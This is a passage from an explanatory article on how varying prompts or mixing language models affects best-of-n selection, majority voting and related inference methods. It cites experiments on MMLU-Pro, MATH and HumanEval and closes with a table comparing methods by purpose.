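Suppose two wordings of a prompt each work on a different half of a set of questions. Where a wording works, the model is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives a particular wrong answer. Where it doesn't work, the model always gives that wrong answer. The table compares taking eight samples from one wording with taking four from each.

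| | One wording | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect checker finds a right answer | 50% | 97% |
| The right answer wins the vote outright | 30% | 0% |

Mixing wordings helps the checker because it gives every question some chance of a right answer, but it ruins the vote because half the samples on every question come from a wording that doesn't work.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a general version of the result for selection. Varying the prompt lowers the failure rate of best-of-n by a factor that grows at least in proportion to

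$$\frac{\mu^2 n}{1+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how much the log of the failure probability varies between prompts, and $\epsilon$ limits how much worse any changed prompt can be overall. A useful change must therefore alter which questions the model solves without making it worse overall. The formula leaves out questions that the model would not solve with any number of samples, although varying the prompts can also leave fewer of these.

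In the experiments, a model first generated ideas for solving each problem, and GPT-4o-mini then received a different idea with each attempt. The table shows how often at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

| Prompts | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt each time | 78.5% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| Ideas from GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| Ideas from four models | 87.0% | 79.0% | 95.1% |

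The MMLU-Pro result is the least convincing, because its questions have at most ten options, so 100 random guesses would almost always include the right one. The gains on MATH and HumanEval are better evidence. Irrelevant ideas, such as flavours for baking, did not help, and neither did repeating the question word for word. When Wang and colleagues took a majority vote on MATH, varied prompts did not consistently improve the results.

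Jang and colleagues varied the phrasing of each question and the order of its options when simulating surveys. This cut the error against real results by 21%, less than half the improvement from asking for the distribution directly. Rewording can also reveal uncertainty when an error depends on the wording, but most TruthfulQA errors in *Rethinking Hallucinations* persisted across prompts. A harm rate averaged over rewordings is meaningful if the rewordings resemble what users write. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that this average could differ greatly from the rate for any single wording.

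Different models can add variation that no setting of one model provides. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o favoured 42, while five other model families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Such differences could help voting, which needs errors to be scattered. If several models each favour a different wrong answer, mixing their samples scatters the errors.

Shared mistakes limit the gain from mixing models. If each model gets 20% of questions wrong, and on half of those all the models give the same wrong answer, no mixture can get the error rate below 10%. Ding found that commercial models share wrong answers more often than chance would predict, which suggests that this limit matters in practice.

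### Which method suits which purpose

An asterisk marks an entry that rests on reasoning, not on a direct test.

| Method | Selection | Voting | Doubt | Search | Rate estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Helps until quality falls | Little effect on a large vote* | Mixed results | Helps while outputs stay coherent* | Needs weights* |
| Verbalized Sampling | Little gain on factual questions | Unknown | Mixed results | Few extra failures found | Unsuitable |
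| Diversity-steered sampling | Gives distinct candidates* | No change after weighting* | Helps | Gives distinct behaviours if they differ in meaning* | Valid with weights* |
| Beam search | Gives distinct but likely candidates* | No gain over the likeliest answer* | Helps on short answers | Misses unlikely outputs* | Gives a lower bound* |
| Rewording the prompt | Helps if changes are relevant | No consistent gain | Reveals errors that depend on wording* | Helps | Valid if wordings match users'* |
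| Mixing models | Helps if they fail on different questions* | Helps if their wrong answers differ* | Helps unless they share errors | Helps when another model writes the prompts | Needs weights and good overlap |
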